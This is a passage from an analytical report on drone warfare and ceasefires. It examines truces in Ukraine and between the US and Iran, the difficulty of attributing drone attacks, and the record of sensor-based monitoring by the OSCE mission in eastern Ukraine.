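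Kherson is one of the most heavily attacked cities in the war. By 10 November, its regional governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, was reporting 700 to 800 drone attacks a day on the city and nearby communities, a rate that would bring more than 4,000 attacks in six days. The drones were no more expensive during the truce, and Russia had not run short of them. In a single night of the truce, it launched 88 Shahed-type drones at other parts of Ukraine (Hodunova, 2026, *Ceasefire in Oleshky enters 30th hour as Russian strikes kill 2*).

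Both governments wanted this truce, at least for a few days, because it let civilians leave and aid enter. It also covered a small area, so commanders had few units to restrain. The case is strong evidence that armies can keep very cheap, remotely piloted drones grounded. It is weaker evidence about whether they would do so for a year along a front of more than 1,000 km.

Truces that cover energy sites have a worse record. Russia and Ukraine both backed a 30-day moratorium on such strikes in March 2025, but Kommersant reports that neither observed it in practice. On 11 October 2026, President Trump declared another. *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump* (Cook, 2026) reports that neither government confirmed it, and Kyiv announced four days later that it was resuming strikes on Russian refineries. Ukraine counted 128 Russian attacks on its energy sites from 2 to 8 November. Because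 neither side had agreed to the October moratorium, these events are weak evidence about violations, but they do show how reluctant both sides were to give up this kind of attack. A refinery or substation is worth far more than a lorry, and a drone that reaches one may cost no more than a car.

### Buffer zones and range

A buffer zone gives warning only for as long as an attacker takes to cross it. A vehicle moving at 20 km/h would cross the 2 km zone in Fortna's finding in six minutes. A 30 km zone would take an hour and a half to cross, and the defender's drones could attack the column the whole way. Drones therefore make a wide zone more useful against a ground advance.

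Drones make distance less useful as protection against bombardment. A propeller-driven Shahed flying at about 180 km/h crosses 100 km in 33 minutes. Struck-Feshchenko reports that Russia plans to raise the share of jet-powered drones in its strikes to 50%, and that Ukraine is preparing for models that fly at 500 km/h, which would cross the same distance in 12 minutes. Hodunova describes a night when 38 of the 88 drones launched were already jet-powered.

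The zone would have to be wider than the weapon's range to keep a city entirely out of reach. That is possible with most FPV drones but not with a drone that flies 1,000 km, because the zone would cover much of both countries. Drones such as Ukraine's Hornet have ranges between these two. According to Conflict Intelligence Team, a Hornet filmed Mariupol from the air about 120 km behind the front. These drones have recently carried Starlink satellite terminals, which let a pilot steer them far beyond the range of an ordinary radio link.

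Drones can also create a buffer zone by force. Altman (2026) reports in *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky* that before the Oleshky truce, Ukrainian drones had driven most Russian troops out of the city and out of a strip up to 30 km deep. The danger of being hit kept the Russians out, not an agreement. When Ukraine stopped attacking for the truce, Ukrainian officials say, the troops came back. A side that uses drones to keep enemy troops out of an area loses that advantage when it stops shooting, unless the truce also bars the enemy from moving in.

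### Weapons hidden near their targets

A buffer zone offers no protection against weapons that are already behind it. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 FPV drones hidden in wooden cabins on the backs of lorries. The cabins' roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew the last few kilometres. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about half of those were destroyed.

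Pilots steered the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, and Ukraine's security service said software could take over if the signal failed, so the drones were remotely piloted or partly autonomous. Fully autonomous drones would be harder to defeat because Russia could not stop them by switching off the network, but the lorries hiding them would still have to get near the targets unnoticed.

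Even at $2,000 each, the 117 drones would have cost less than $250,000, and they destroyed types of bomber that Russia no longer builds. But the price of a drone is a poor measure of what an attack like this requires, because the operation took more than 18 months to prepare and relied on agents, lorries and drivers inside Russia.

No truce was in force in June 2025, and Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the day after the attack. During a truce, however, a party could spend months putting such weapons in place without firing a shot, which would increase its gain from striking first while the front line looked quiet.

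What follows the first strike determines whether that gain is large enough to restart a war. Ukraine destroyed valuable aircraft but took no land, and Russian air attacks continued. Israel gained more from a similar attack on 13 June 2025, when its agents used drones smuggled into Iran against air defences and missile launchers at the start of a 12-day war. The drones helped clear the way for piloted aircraft, which did most of the damage. Hidden drones are thus most dangerous to a truce when their owner has other forces ready to exploit the surprise. Such attacks are also hard to repeat, because the victim begins to search lorries and build shelters.

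### Rearming while the guns are silent

An army may use up drones in wartime as quickly as its factories make them, but during a truce it can stockpile them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army makes 100 drones a day and launches them all, while the defender can stop 90 a night. Ten get through each night, or 600 in 60 nights. If the army instead saves its drones during a 60-day truce, it will have 6,000 and can launch 1,000 a night for six nights. If the defender can still stop only 90 a night, 5,460 get through. That is about nine times as many from the same number of drones, because they arrive over six nights instead of 60.

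The defender can also use the 60 days. If it builds enough interceptors to stop 500 drones a night, the number that get through falls to 3,000. The risk to the truce therefore depends on which side recovers faster. When both sides are producing drones, a few weeks of output would rarely shift the odds of victory by the 25 percentage points in Powell's simplest case. The danger is greater if one side starts the truce with its industry in ruins, because that side has the most to regain.

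Iran was in that position in April 2026. On 21 May, six weeks after its truce with the United States began, CNN reported that Iran had already restarted some drone production (Cohen and Bertrand, 2026, *Iran Rebuilding Military Industrial Base Faster than Expected, Already Producing Drones*). That claim came from two people familiar with US intelligence assessments, and the broader claim that Iran was recovering much faster than expected came from four. One US official said Iran could fully restore its ability to attack with drones in as little as six months.

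Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran rebuilding military industrial base faster than expected* (2026). The sources were anonymous, and the story appeared a day after Trump said the United States was ready to attack again if Iran refused a deal. But the claim is plausible because Iran had kept some of its missiles and drones, and Shaheds are much simpler to build than ballistic missiles. According to an Asia Times article, Iran also designed its war industry to keep working after heavy bombing.

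Producing weapons domestically violates a ceasefire only if the terms forbid it. Restarting production can still damage trust, because an opponent that expects Iran to be back at full strength in six months has a reason to attack before then.

So far, events have not followed that logic closely. The truce survived repeated skirmishes in its first two months, and the June exchange of fire between Israel and Iran ended within hours, according to the Associated Press's *Israel and Iran appear to pause strikes after trading fire* (2026). By then, retaliation had not restarted the full war.

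In July the same approach failed. Iran struck commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States retaliated with two rounds of strikes (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026). On 8 July, Trump said he believed the ceasefire was over (ABC News, *New attacks raise questions about what comes next in the Iran war*, 2026). The immediate cause of the breakdown was the attacks on shipping, not the rebuilding of Iran's drone industry. Rearmament may have made Washington less patient, but the sequence of events does not prove it.

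Full-scale war had apparently not resumed by the autumn. Vedomosti's *Чем важно перемирие России с Украиной и эвакуация Алешек на Херсонщине* (2026) cites a 1 November Axios report that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had urged Trump to resume the war after the American elections. If the US official's estimate was right, Iran could have restored its drone force at about the same time.

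Oleshky is a smaller and faster example. Prokudin said Russia had used the truce to rotate its troops, rebuild destroyed positions and bring in drones, artillery, ammunition and fuel. By his account, Russian soldiers also searched for basements where drone pilots could hide, and Russia restored in six days what Ukraine had needed about a year to destroy. Altman notes that Russia has not commented and that the claims are unverified, although a video posted the day after the truce ended shows Russian forces moving back into the city.

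Ukrainian officials had reasons to exaggerate, since they had to explain a truce that some people now regretted. They also said that Russia refused to extend the truce. If Ukraine offered an extension while Russian troops were arriving in large numbers, it must have thought continued quiet was worth the risk, or not yet have understood how much was changing. And because Ukraine reported no violations, the terms may not have prohibited the build-up. Even so, a government that feels cheated by a lawful build-up will be slower to accept the next truce.

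### Seizing land and bombarding from a distance

Massed drones have made it very hard to take ground in Ukraine. In 2025, Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory, with enormous loss of life. Mines, artillery and tired infantry also slowed the advance. Nearly all the drones used were remotely piloted or partly autonomous.

If the same is true when a truce breaks down, drones reduce the gain from a surprise invasion. That could make a deal possible, as it did in the earlier example when the first striker's chance of winning fell from 70% to 55%.

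Surprise on the ground can still work where the defenders are few or cannot see. In August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed a thinly guarded border into Russia's Kursk region and claimed about 1,000 square kilometres within a week, although both armies already had large numbers of drones. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small, cheap commercial drones to blind the defence, bombing cameras and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border before its fighters broke through.

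A truce also removes part of the protection that drones give a defender. Drones stop an offensive mainly by hitting troops while they assemble and approach, and a truce forbids those strikes. The defender may see an army gather a few kilometres away and be unable to fire until it moves. Events at Oleshky suggest that troops can quickly return to ground that was too dangerous a week earlier. Even so, they would have to cross the remaining distance under fire and then hold what they took. Drones probably still favour the defender against an attempt to seize land, as long as the defender keeps its own drones ready and the terms keep large forces away from the line.

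Cheap, long-range drones favour the attacker in bombardment. Air defences can stop most of a salvo, but only a few drones need to reach a power station, and the attacker does not have to hold any ground afterwards. The number of drones launched is still growing. Russia said it had shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one attack in November 2026, the most it had ever claimed, according to PBS News' *Russia says its defenses intercepted over 1,300 Ukrainian drones* (2026).

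During the truce of May 2026, bombardment stopped while ground assaults continued. This seems to suggest that long-range strikes are not the more tempting violation, but the assaults were part of a battle that had never paused, and they gained little. The bombardment stopped because both governments chose to halt it for three days. Leaders can easily order such strikes or call them off before launch, so the strikes depend more than a land offensive does on what leaders expect to gain that week. Each government may therefore need a continuing reason to hold back its long-range drones during a truce, such as the near certainty of a reply in kind.

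Autonomy could strengthen both attack and defence. Fully autonomous drones do not need a pilot each, so an army that built up a stockpile during a truce could use it in the first hour of an attack. Conflict Intelligence Team describes a defensive example, a Ukrainian gun turret that detects and tracks drones by itself and needs a person only to press a button to fire. More than ten units already use it. A turret like this is fixed in place and cannot attack a city, so it could lower the gain from a surprise attack without giving its owner a new way to launch one.

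## Can an attack during a truce be traced to whoever ordered it?

The threat of retaliation in kind deters an attack only if the attacker expects the victim to know whom to hit. To attribute an attack, investigators have to establish what the weapon was, where it took off, who launched it and who gave the order. Each step needs different evidence. If investigators get each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, they get all four right only 41% of the time. That is below the roughly 44% chance of being caught and blamed that was needed to keep a party from breaking the truce in the earlier example, where a violation brought a gain of 40.

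### From the wreck to the order

Investigators can usually identify a weapon from its wreckage. Engines, wings and circuit boards differ between models, and a serial number can tie a part to a factory or a batch. But the user is harder to identify than the maker, since Russia builds its own Shaheds and Iran has supplied drones to several armed groups.

In November 2026, drones killed two Italian technicians at an air-defence site in Kuwait. *Iran Denies Role in Drone Attack on Kuwait Base* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes Italy's foreign minister as saying the drones were "of Iranian origin". *Two Italians killed in drone attack in Kuwait* (The New Indian Express, 2026) renders what appears to be the same statement as "Iranian-made". "Of Iranian origin" could mean that the drones flew from Iran, while "Iranian-made" means only that they were built there. Kuwait's defence ministry called it an Iranian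 attack, according to *Kuwait* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), but Iran's military denied any role.

A rocket's launch site is easier to find than a drone's. An unguided rocket follows a fixed arc, so its crater shows roughly where it came from. On 24 January 2015, while the first Minsk ceasefire was nominally in force, rockets killed about 30 people in the Ukrainian city of Mariupol. The OSCE's observer mission had no mandate to assign blame, but it examined the craters and reported the same day that the rockets had come from areas held by Russian-backed forces.

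A drone can turn several times in flight, so its final direction may reveal little about where it was launched. Investigators need a radar track of the whole flight, but radar can miss a small drone flying low behind hills or below the horizon. A drone's range is a cruder clue. After drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi oil plants in September 2019, Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack. UN experts thought the claim was probably false because the weapons could not have flown that far from Houthi territory and had approached from the north. This evidence did not prove who was responsible.

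Radio signals can help investigators find the people who launched a drone. The pilot of an FPV drone transmits commands, and receivers in two places can each take a bearing on the signal, which comes from the point where the bearings cross. A drone steered over a fibre-optic link emits no radio signal but trails a thin cable that leads back towards its pilot. Investigators may also be able to recover the take-off point and route from a drone's memory if the chip survives the explosion and the owner has not encrypted the data.

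An order to attack rarely leaves a trace on the weapon. In 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat named Russian officers, including a general, whom it held responsible for the Mariupol attack. It relied heavily on phone calls that Ukraine's security service had intercepted. The investigation took more than three years, whereas the observers had found where the rockets came from in less than a day.

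### What full autonomy removes

A fully autonomous drone without a communications link has no pilot whose signal investigators could trace. The drones in the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 transmitted nothing. A simpler drone that flies to fixed coordinates can also transmit nothing, so the lack of a link removes this evidence whether or not the drone chooses its own target. A crew could also set such a drone to launch on a timer and be far away when it takes off.

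Autonomy may also add some evidence. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, as the Zaporizhzhia drones apparently did, needs images of its route, and these might help trace it back towards the launch site. This is an inference, and the drone's owner could prevent such tracing by loading a much larger map or programming the drone to erase its memory before impact.

| Step | Main evidence | Effect of full autonomy without a link |
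|---|---|---|
| What was the weapon? | Wreckage, serial numbers | Little changes, though ordinary commercial computers reveal less about the maker. |
| Where did it take off? | Radar tracks, range, onboard memory | The drone emits no signal to follow, but stored terrain images may help. |
| Who launched it? | Radio signals, witnesses, phone records | There is no pilot to locate, and the crew can leave before take-off. |
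| On whose orders? | Intercepted calls, documents, testimony | Commanders still have to talk to each other, but their order may name only a type of target. |

### Nine days at Khor Mor

An investigation in Iraq shows how far this evidence can help trace an attack. On 26 November 2025, two drones attacked the Khor Mor gas field, which supplies more than 80% of the electricity in Iraq's semi-autonomous Kurdistan Region. One hit the site, where a storage tank caught fire, and the other fell nearby. The region then had no power for more than three days, according to The New Arab's *Iraq reveals results of probe on Khor Mor gas field drone attack* (2025).

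Three days after the attack on the Khor Mor field, investigators had not determined whether a missile or a drone had hit it, according to a source cited in Shafaq News's *Probe inconclusive on Kurdistan’s Khor Mor strike* (2025). Technical teams collected the remains of both drones to extract their internal memory, according to Kurdistan24's *Iraq’s Prime Minister Approves Findings of Khor Mor Attack Investigation*. By 5 December, the government had announced that the drones took off east of Tuz Khurmatu and that investigators had identified some of the people involved, including some already wanted by the courts.

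The inquiry reported answers to the first three questions in nine days. The field had already been attacked ten times from the same direction, an advantage few truce investigations would have. The government did not say which group the suspects belonged to or who had given the order. Officials have not said how the drones were guided, so the case does not show whether investigators could do as well with autonomous ones.

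### The oil fields of Iraqi Kurdistan

An earlier series of attacks in the same region remained in dispute. Shafaq News reported that it began in June 2025 with strikes on Iraqi military radars, within hours of the announcement of an Iran-Israel ceasefire. Between 14 and 16 July, drones hit five oil fields. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq Damage to Kurdistan Region Oil Fields Puts Rights at Risk* (2025) attributes those strikes to "unknown groups", and nobody claimed them.

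*Militias Strain Credibility by Denying Involvement in Kurdistan Drone Attacks*, published by The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reports that all the debris analysts identified came from drones supplied by Iran: nine Shahed-101s and one KAS-04. Iran-backed militias in Iraq had used the Shahed-101 hundreds of times since 2023, and some had threatened Kurdistan shortly before the attacks. The institute considered the evidence against the militias overwhelming. But several of them had the same drone, so analysts could not tell from the debris which militia was responsible.

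The militias denied involvement. Qais al-Khazali, who leads one of them, asked "who benefits from this act?" and hinted that the Kurdish government had arranged the attacks itself. After the Khor Mor attack, the analyst Bahrooz Jaafer also considered who benefited, but he told The New Arab that it was Iran that did, because it does not want Kurdish gas exported through Turkey. Motive is weak evidence when people can use it to accuse opposite sides.

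An Iraqi military spokesman said the government had identified a single party responsible for the drone attacks, which it did not name. He said the drones were all of one type and had been launched from inside Iraq. The National's *Iraq investigates drone attacks on military radars and Kurdish oilfields* (2025) reports that he was referring to the June radar strikes and that the oil field inquiry was still open, but Kurdistan24's *Iraq Says It Has Identified Drone Attackers on KRG Oil Infrastructure* presents the same conclusion as a finding about the oil fields. The Popular Mobilisation Forces, the umbrella organisation of mostly Iran-backed groups that Kurdish officials had accused, joined the official investigation.

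### Deterrence when the culprit is uncertain

Baliga and colleagues modeled this situation with several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike. The defender then sees a signal, such as an identifiable wreck, and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. The signal can raise a false alarm, miss an attack or point to the wrong culprit.

A defender gains y from retaliating but loses 1 if the party it hits is innocent. If it thinks a suspect is guilty with probability b, its expected benefit from retaliating is y − (1 − b), so it retaliates when b is greater than 1 − y. A defender with y = 0.25 therefore needs to be more than 75% sure of the suspect's guilt.

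An attacker weighs what it gains from a strike against how much the strike raises its risk of retaliation. Suppose it faces a 60% chance of retaliation if it attacks. If it faces no risk when it holds back, attacking raises its risk by 60 percentage points. If false alarms would bring retaliation 40% of the time anyway, attacking raises its risk by only 20 points. A victim that retaliates after every unexplained explosion therefore gives its enemies less reason to hold back.

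### Three suspects and one wreck

Suppose a drone hits a power station during a truce and there are three suspects. Their past behaviour suggests a 60% chance that A did it, 30% for B and 10% for C. A uses drones of the wreck's design in 50% of its attacks, while B and C each use them in 80% of theirs. Bayes' rule multiplies each suspect's prior probability by the chance that their attack would leave such a wreck, then divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.62.

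| Suspect | Prior | Chance of this wreck | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The wreck has made the victim less sure who ordered the attack. A is still the most likely culprit, but retaliating against A would carry a 52% chance of punishing the wrong party. That is too high for a defender who wants to be 75% sure, or even for one who only wants to be right more often than wrong.

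A second piece of evidence can change the decision. Suppose a radar track leads back to an area from which A launches 90% of its drones and B and C each launch 20% of theirs. If the choice of design doesn't depend on the launch site, the probability that A was responsible rises to 81%, and the defender retaliates.

The example also shows why one aggressive suspect makes the others bolder. Suppose A starts attacking twice as often, while B and C do not change. After the same wreck, the probability of guilt falls from 39% to 26% for B and from 13% to 9% for C. Both now run less risk of retaliation, so they have more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues prove that in their model a more aggressive attacker never makes the others attack less, and generally makes them attack more. The effect is limited because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others, so if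 all three double their attacks, each is as suspect as before.

An attacker can also make another party look guilty. In the model, the best party to imitate is one that is already aggressive and whose attacks are usually easy to detect and identify, because evidence against it is convincing. American officials said that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked computers at the 2018 Winter Olympics. Imitating another party's drone could be as simple as buying the same commercial parts or repairing a captured drone, but faking the launch site would be harder.

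### When better evidence helps

In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender correctly identifies who was behind the additional ones, or if better detection leaves its ability to identify culprits unchanged. But missing an attack can be better than misattributing it. Suppose there are three potential attackers, A, B and C, and C's attacks leave evidence too weak to justify retaliating against C. Detecting C's attacks then only muddies the evidence against A and B, so the defender would deter A and B better if it never noticed C's attacks.

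Other improvements can backfire. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks but retaliates whenever it sees evidence against either country. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the evidence from the newly detected ones points to Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating on that evidence, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes evidence against Israel less reliable too. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

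Looking for conclusive proof can also weaken deterrence. In the paper's second case, the United States retaliates for some attacks that appear to come from North Korean servers. Its analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of attacks. When they don't find it, they now suspect a false alarm, and the chance that the United States retaliates falls from two-thirds to one-third. North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. A truce commission that sometimes recovers a drone's serial number could weaken deterrence in the same way if it starts to treat every strike without one as doubtful.

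A defender can limit this problem by committing to a policy in advance. Under the best policy in the model, the defender retaliates more readily after some kinds of evidence but sometimes less readily when the evidence is very ambiguous. Baliga explains in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that a government should react strongly once the evidence meets its standard of proof. When the evidence is unclear, the government may do better to hold back, because others could exploit an automatic response.

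In the model, giving the defender a weaker weapon can also reduce deterrence, because a defender unsure who attacked may use it instead of a stronger one. Cheap drones are such a weapon, so the tit-for-tat replies that help a truce survive small violations may also do less to deter them. But the model leaves out the risk that heavy retaliation could destroy a truce, which makes mild retaliation look worse than it is.

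### From hacking to drones

Baliga and colleagues were mainly concerned with cyberattacks, though they note that attribution is also especially difficult in fighting insurgents, where several factions may be suspects. Some parts of their model are less useful for drones, because missed attacks are a smaller problem. A drone strike that sets an oil tank on fire is obvious, while a cyberattack can go unnoticed for a long time. The Stuxnet worm, for example, damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while Iran blamed faulty parts and incompetence.

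False alarms remain possible because a real explosion may not be an enemy attack. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a large Russian bombardment of Ukraine. Many people first suspected Russia, but Poland and NATO concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

The model assumes that each attacker decides for itself, so it fits less well when one party attacks on another's orders. During the truce between the United States and Iran in 2026, small cells in the Iraqi desert launched at least seven drone attacks on Gulf states, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Al-Monitor, *Exclusive-Iran's Revolutionary Guards set up covert Iraqi cells to attack Gulf neighbors* (2026). Iraqi sources said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had set up the cells outside the usual militia networks to avoid detection. If so, investigators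 could have found the launch sites and still blamed the wrong commanders.

The model is therefore most useful where several groups own similar drones, as in Iraq, and less useful where two armies face each other across a ceasefire line.

### When there is only one likely enemy

In a war between two states, it is usually obvious which side launched an attack. When a hundred Shaheds fly towards Kyiv, nobody doubts that Russia sent them. Suppose a victim is 98% sure that its enemy was responsible, and then finds the kind of wreckage that would be twice as likely if someone else had attacked. It should still be 96% sure. Most of the worry about untraceable drones is therefore misplaced for truces between two states, where the dispute is about whether the enemy's leaders ordered the strike and what they meant to hit.

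The attack on Kuwait's international airport on 3 June 2026, during the truce between the United States and Iran, led to this kind of argument. Kuwait said Iranian drones had killed one person and wounded dozens in a passenger terminal, according to Michigan Public's *Kuwait says Iranian drones hit airport and killed 1* (2026). A spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards said their own investigation had found that Iran did not target the terminal. He blamed an American Patriot interceptor that malfunctioned after failing to stop Iranian missiles, according to Shafaq News' *US, Iran trade blame over Kuwait airport damage*. Even on this account, Iran had fired missiles that day. The spokesman was disputing which weapon hit the building and whether anyone had aimed at it.

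Kuwait's civil aviation authority released security camera footage of a projectile hitting an airport terminal's roof and presented it as proof of a direct Iranian strike, according to The National's *Kuwait releases footage of deadly airport attack after Iran denies responsibility* (2026). Such footage may help distinguish a drone from a falling interceptor, but it cannot show whether someone in Tehran chose the terminal, a junior officer entered the wrong coordinates, or jamming pushed a drone off course.

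Investigators can sometimes infer intent from a pattern of hits. If five drones each had an independent one in twenty chance of straying into the same substation, all five would do so once in 3.2 million times, so five hits would be strong evidence of a deliberate attack. This inference is weaker for fully autonomous drones that share software, because one fault could send all five to the same wrong target.

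### Knowing the culprit and naming it

Governments do not always name the attackers they have identified. By August 2025, a deputy speaker of Iraq's parliament was saying the federal government knew which groups were behind that summer's drone attacks. Kurdistan24's *Baghdad Lacks 'Courage' to Name Perpetrators of Drone Attacks on Kurdistan Region* reports that Hoshyar Zebari, a Kurdish politician and former foreign minister, accused the government of lacking the "courage" to name them. The accused groups belong to Iraq's armed forces, so naming them would have meant accusing part of the state. Jaafer thought investigators named no one after the Khor Mor attack because the attack so clearly served Iran's interests.

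Kurdish officials, by contrast, blamed militias without waiting for the evidence. Their interior minister said on 17 July 2025, one day after the last of the five oil fields was hit, that the attacks "require no investigation", according to Peregraf's *Drone Attacks Halted*. He may well have been right about the militias. But an accusation made that early will not persuade anyone who doubts the accuser, because they cannot tell it from a false one.

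The same problem arose in August 2026, after drones struck the office of the Kurdish prime minister. Kurdish authorities identified two Hadid-110 drones and said they had come from Iran (Mahmoud, *Drone attacks target Kurdistan prime minister's office in Erbil*, 2026). Iran called the incident a ploy to damage relations, and Baghdad announced its own investigation (Arab News, *Iraq to probe drone attack on Kurdistan PM’s office*, 2026).

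Even governments that agree on the culprit may respond differently. After the airport attack, Kuwait expelled two Iranian diplomats, and the American military called the strike "deliberate, calculated, and unjustified", The Jerusalem Post reported. But President Trump brushed it off, according to The National. Washington had publicly blamed Iran for a deliberate attack, but Trump apparently did not want to end the truce over it.

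The compliance condition can include this reluctance. Suppose the victim detects 90% of violations, correctly attributes 80% of those, and is willing to act on 30% of the cases it solves. A violator then faces consequences about 22% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3). Raising correct attribution to 95% increases that only to about 26%, whereas doubling the victim's willingness to act increases it to about 43%. The victim may have good reasons to stay silent, such as protecting an informant or saving the truce. But if an attacker expects silence, the victim's ability to recover data from the drone's memory will do little to deter it.

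## Can monitors verify a truce between forces with autonomous weapons?

Monitors verify a truce by observing what the parties do and judging whether it breaks the terms. Cameras, drones and acoustic sensors have made observing easier, but small autonomous weapons make both tasks harder. They are easy to hide, and nobody can tell by looking at a drone whether its software will choose a target by itself. Even the best-equipped ceasefire mission so far, in eastern Ukraine, had little effect on how the two sides behaved, mainly because violations had no consequences.

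### Almost 700 violations a day

The OSCE set up its Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine (SMM) in March 2014, three days after Russia formally annexed Crimea and before the war in the Donbas began. Its original job was to reduce tensions by observing, reporting and encouraging dialogue. The Minsk agreements then called for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of heavy weapons, and the SMM took on monitoring both. Its mandate never changed because, according to Friedrich and Mackiewicz, officials feared the OSCE's 57 member states, which include Russia, would fail to agree on a new one.

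The mission eventually had almost 700 unarmed monitors and more technology than any earlier ceasefire mission. Charap and colleagues list more than 50 short- and medium-range drones, several long-range ones, 24 fixed cameras, acoustic sensors and satellite images. The drones could inspect minefields and places that patrols could not reach. Drones and cameras also worked at night, when about half of the observed violations took place. By April 2021, the fixed cameras had recorded 279,000 violations, about a fifth of the total.

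Each of the SMM's monitoring methods had limits. The acoustic sensors could locate a single shot, but the mission doubted that it could interpret their readings from a battle in which many weapons fired at once. The SMM needed a contractor to fly its long-range drones, which took up 17% of its budget in 2016. It did not use counter-battery radar, which traces shells back to the gun, because soldiers might have mistaken the signals for those of an enemy radar and fired at the crew. After a mine killed a medic in 2017, patrols kept to paved roads.

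The parties also jammed the monitors' drones and destroyed or disabled their cameras. Friedrich and Mackiewicz say Russian-backed forces were especially responsible. Monitors often could not enter areas those forces held. Russia alone controlled about 400 km of the border, and satellite images showed only some of the troops and equipment that crossed it.

Even so, the SMM documented more than 1.5 million violations from 2016 to 2021, or almost 700 a day. That total is hard to interpret because the parties had never agreed on what counted as a violation. The mission's reports gave figures such as the number of shells or bullets fired, so a long burst into an empty field could add more to the count than one shell that hit a house.

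The reports also left out who was responsible for violations. According to Verjee and Sticher, in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, the mission avoided assigning blame even where monitors could infer it, because it needed the approval of Russia and other states to continue. Outside governments then criticised violations selectively. Western states mostly condemned the separatists, while Russia and its allies emphasised what Ukraine had done. Criticism from a violator's own supporters would probably have mattered more, but it was rare.

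Some experts doubt that monitors should assign blame. They think monitoring works better for building confidence than for policing, and that an accused party may stop cooperating. Friedrich and Mackiewicz accept that attribution would probably have made the SMM's work harder, but argue that it could have forced some accountability on Russia.

Counting more violations achieved little because so few had consequences. If only one in 50 detected violations has consequences, doubling the share that monitors detect from 40% to 80% raises q, the probability that a violation is detected and has consequences, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

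The mission did better on a smaller scale. It negotiated local pauses, known as "windows of silence", to let crews repair infrastructure on the front line or let aid through. Both sides could benefit from these pauses, which probably helps explain why they agreed to them.

### What the Minsk agreements left out

Negotiators produced the second Minsk agreement of February 2015 in about a week, finishing with 16 hours of overnight talks. Ukraine was under pressure to sign because Russian and Russian-backed forces were advancing around the town of Debaltseve. The text, only about 1,000 words long, ordered both sides to pull back heavy weapons but gave no coordinates for the lines from which to measure the withdrawal, so monitors who found a howitzer could not always tell whether it was in the wrong place.

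The agreement also did not name Russia as a party to the conflict. Russia denied that its forces were directly involved, and the agreement gave it no obligations that monitors could check. The order of other duties was unclear. Ukraine was supposed to reform its constitution by the end of 2015, but the agreement did not specify whether it still had to do so if the ceasefire and the withdrawal had not happened.

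The political terms gave both governments reasons to stall. The separatist areas were to hold local elections before Ukraine regained control of its border there. Kyiv believed this would let Russia control the vote and gain lasting influence over Ukrainian politics. Moscow's main concern was Ukraine's alignment with the West, which the agreement did not directly address. Charap and colleagues conclude that Russia had little incentive to comply.

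The bodies meant to settle disputes were weak too. Russian and Ukrainian officers served together in a joint centre until the Russians left in December 2017. An official who took part in the wider talks recalled that meetings had no clear agendas or minutes and that participants argued about what had happened at the previous one. Fighting became much less intense after the second agreement, but it never stopped.

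These faults make the SMM an imperfect test of sensors. Observation alone was not enough there, but we don't know what the same cameras could have done under a clear agreement with penalties. The UN force in Cyprus is a more encouraging case. When the UN cut the force from 1,224 people to 860 in 2005, it installed cameras at the points in central Nicosia where violations were most frequent. Staff watched the pictures from an operations centre and could send a patrol. Charap and colleagues credit the cameras with helping the smaller force carry on. But Cyprus has a marked buffer zone, and its two sides had stopped large-scale fighting three decades earlier, so the cameras were helping to maintain a truce that both sides were already largely keeping.

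### When sensors improve compliance

In *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?*, Sticher and Verjee (2023) developed a framework for judging what sensors add to a ceasefire and applied it to the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine (SMM). They found that sensors let the mission observe more but had little effect on compliance.

Their work, as Charap and colleagues relay it, suggests two ways in which sensors could do more. Clear evidence from a neutral source might push outside governments to punish a violator, which they are often reluctant to do because it can hurt them too. This raises q in the compliance condition. Sensors might also show that a violation was accidental or the work of a rogue unit, giving the other side less reason to retaliate. This lowers e, the risk of an accidental collapse.

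Punishment and reassurance both depend on someone's willingness to respond to evidence. For punishment, an outside government must be ready to act once it is sure of the facts, and for reassurance, the parties must want the truce but fear each other. Both conditions were largely missing in eastern Ukraine, which may be why the sensors achieved so little there.

Sensors might also help before they record anything, because accepting them, like accepting inspections, can signal good faith. GCSP cites Sticher and Verjee on this point. However, the signal is weak if a party can easily evade the sensors or expects no penalty for a detected violation.

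### How sensors can cause new violations

Monitoring can also make a truce worse. In *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring*, Verjee (2025) studied missions in Kosovo, South Sudan, Sri Lanka and Ukraine and concluded that monitors can both restrain and provoke the parties. In research on sensors in Ukraine, based on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors, Verjee identifies four ways the technology can lead to new violence.

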